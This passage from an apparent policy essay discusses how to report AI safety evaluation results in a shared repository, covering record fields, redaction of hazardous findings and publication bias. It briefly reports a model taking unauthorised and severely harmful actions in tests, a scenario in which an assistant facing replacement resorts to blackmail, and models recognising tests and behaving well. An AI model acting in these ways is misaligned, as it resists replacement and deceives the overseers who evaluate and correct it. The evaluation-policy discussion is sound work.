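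Readers usually can't use the formula to convert one kind of score into another. Two models could both average 20% on a set of 100 tasks. One might have a 20% chance of solving each task, so allowing ten attempts would raise its score to 89%. The other might always solve the same 20 tasks and never the rest, so its score would stay at 20% however often it tried. Readers would need results for each task to tell the two models apart.

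The number of runs matters just as much. If an evaluator sees two successes in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 56%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts could then be from about 22% to almost 100%. With 20 successes in 100 runs, the range for that chance narrows to between 74% and 97%.

A useful record would therefore need at least these fields:

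| Field | Example entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version and test date | Developers change models without renaming them |
| Safeguards | Filters off, refusal training on | They can lower a score tenfold |
| Tools | Web browser and code execution | Better tools can bring out more ability |
| Attempts | Ten per task; any success counts | They can turn 20% into 89% |
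| Spending | $50 per attempt | It indicates what an attack would cost |
| Access level | Unreleased model with its full reasoning | It limits what the evaluator could have found |
| Uncertainty | 20%, with a range of 13% to 29% | A score from ten runs may be mostly luck |
| Funder | A charity, plus free tokens from the developer | Readers can look for conflicts of interest |
| Redactions | Two answers removed as hazardous | Readers know that something is missing |

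### Existing results, and how much they leave out

Researchers have already built a shared format and a public database for test results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Hugging Face, which signed the Paris Call, hosts the database. Each record has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and how to interpret the score. It also distinguishes tests run by the developer from those run by an independent party.

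The database shows why such details matter. People had reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same test of general knowledge because they had used different testing software. When Batzner and colleagues compared two programs for running AI agents on one benchmark, the cheaper program raised the accuracy of one Claude model and lowered that of another.

They also reran some published tests and found that one model, Pythia, had blank official answers on a reasoning test, which had scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia produced answers and scored slightly higher. The fault did little harm there, but blank answers on a test of weapons knowledge could make a dangerous model look safe.

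Only 27% of results in the database include the name of the service that ran the model, and 23% include the limit on the length of its answers, averaged across the 31 reporting formats. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because they would otherwise have to exclude most existing results. That is sensible for old results, but the Paris signatories could require evaluators to fill in every field for new ones or explain why they can't.

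The format would need additions for safety testing. The overview by Batzner and colleagues mentions no dedicated field for safeguards, funders or redactions, although contributors can add further details. The format only partly supports tests in which several agents work together, as thousands did in OpenAI's July incident. Its rule that nobody can change a record after acceptance is worth copying, because it keeps corrections visible next to the original.

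System cards are the obvious source of results on frontier models, but developers write them to explain a release decision, and many of their conclusions are hard to compare across developers. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, places the model at the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds. This helps readers follow Anthropic's models over time, but it is much less useful for comparing them with OpenAI's, because OpenAI sets its own thresholds. Each record in the repository should state whether such a conclusion is based on a measurement or was adopted as a precaution.

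Percentages can be just as hard to compare. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of Anthropic's simulated runs, but took unauthorised actions in 21% of AISI's runs in July. Both figures may be right, because the two organisations used different tests and counted different things. If the repository didn't list the test conditions next to each number, a reader might think that one organisation had made a mistake.

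### What may need to stay secret

The term "non-sensitive" would be easier to apply if the signatories listed the kinds of information that a contributor may withhold. The four main candidates each need different treatment.

**Hazardous knowledge** includes a model's correct answers about how to culture a pathogen or build a weapon. This information can stay dangerous for decades, so delaying publication does not help. An evaluator can usually still publish the general subject, the number of questions and the success rate.

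**Ways around safeguards** are prompts and tricks that make a model answer harmful requests. For a closed model, they are much less useful to attackers once the developer has fixed the problem. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and the repository could set a similar deadline. A deadline would not work for open-weight models, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using the old version.

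**Trade secrets**, such as training methods, need protection mainly for the company's sake. Disclosing a few of them could also endanger the public, which was part of Anthropic's reason for withholding METR's evidence from a parliamentary committee. A company that removes trade secrets should at least have to describe what it removed and why, as California already requires.

**Test questions** lose their value if developers train models on them, even by accident, because a model can then repeat memorised answers. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this makes the model look more capable than it is. In a propensity test, it may make the model look safer, because a model that has read about a test may recognise it and behave well. This is a serious concern for a now-famous scenario in Inspect Evals, in which a company's AI assistant faces replacement and may resort to blackmail.

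Evaluators can publish a few sample questions, keep the rest secret, and release the full set when they retire the test. They can also keep adding new questions, as LiveBench, another test in the collection, does. However, outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes.

A finding that merely embarrasses the developer fits none of these categories, so it would be harder to withhold under a list of permitted reasons than under the word "non-sensitive" alone.

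### Who should decide what is sensitive

No developer, government or outside evaluator should have the final say alone. Developers know their own trade secrets best and governments know most about weapons, but both may have reasons to hide a bad result. An outside evaluator may also have a reason to hide one if it wants to be invited back.

The developer or evaluator could propose a redaction, and a small panel could settle disputes. For hazardous knowledge, the panel would need weapons specialists with security clearance. It should also include people from more than one country and exclude anyone from the company whose model is under discussion. The biology trial with 153 beginners had a similar advisory board, except that each funder, including an industry group, had a seat on it.

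The panel would also need a deadline, after which the evaluator could publish anything the developer had not justified withholding. Otherwise, a developer could delay its response until customers had moved on to the next model, when the finding would matter much less. Hazardous knowledge would have to be an exception, because a late decision is better than publishing instructions for a weapon by default.

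OpenAI has already agreed with Apollo Research not to redact findings merely because they are unfavourable. The signatories could adopt that rule for the whole repository without creating a new institution, even if companies object to an outside panel handling their secrets.

### Whether the repository would make models look safer

Critics could reasonably object that a collection of "non-sensitive" findings would be worse than none, because it would leave out the most alarming results. Suppose evaluators run 100 tests and 20 have alarming results. If they publish 90% of the reassuring results but only 30% of the alarming ones, the repository will contain 72 reassuring results and 6 alarming ones. About 8% of the published results would be alarming, compared with 20% of all results.

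In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues measured a similar effect in medicine by comparing journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the trial results that companies had submitted to the US regulator. The regulator considered 51% of the trials positive, but 94% of those in the journals appeared positive. Doctors who read only the journals would have thought the drugs worked better than they did.

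The bias in AI testing could arise even if everyone acted in good faith. The more information a model can give about making a weapon, the more of its answers an evaluator has to withhold, whereas the evaluator could publish a harmless model's results in full.

Some pressures counter this bias. A developer may publicise an alarming ability because it makes the model sound powerful, and AISI gains attention when it finds a serious flaw. But these pressures would not reliably cancel out the bias, and they apply more to impressive capabilities than to embarrassing behaviour such as deception.

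One remedy is to register tests in advance. Before starting, the evaluator would record the model, the test, the planned number of attempts and the main result it would report. The record would stay open until the evaluator added the result or a reason for withholding it. If a company ran five versions of a test and published only the most flattering one, four records would remain open. Red-teamers need to improvise, so they should remain free to run unplanned tests if they label them as unplanned.

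Developers would not want to reveal an unreleased model by registering a test of it. They could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the test plan, which is a short code computed from the document. Other people could not work out a well-protected plan from its hash, but once the developer released the plan, they could check that nobody had changed it. The repository would have to number the hashes and require developers to release every plan eventually. Otherwise a developer could register a hundred secret plans and reveal only those whose tests turned out well.

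Another remedy is to publish only a summary verdict when the details are too dangerous to release. An evaluator could report that a model had crossed an agreed threshold, that it had not, or that the test was inconclusive. Verdicts are short and easy to compare, but they require shared thresholds, which the Paris Call does not have. Readers would also have to trust the evaluator. Some verdicts may themselves be sensitive, because announcing that a particular open-weight model can help make a nerve agent would show criminals which model to download.

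The simplest remedy is to publish how many results were withheld for each model, and why. In the example of 100 tests, readers would then know that 22 results were missing and could work out that between 6% and 28% of the tests had alarming results, instead of assuming 8%. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the count. But the count is accurate only if the list of tests is complete, and a company that runs its tests in private can leave one off the list unless someone inside, such as an embedded evaluator, can check.
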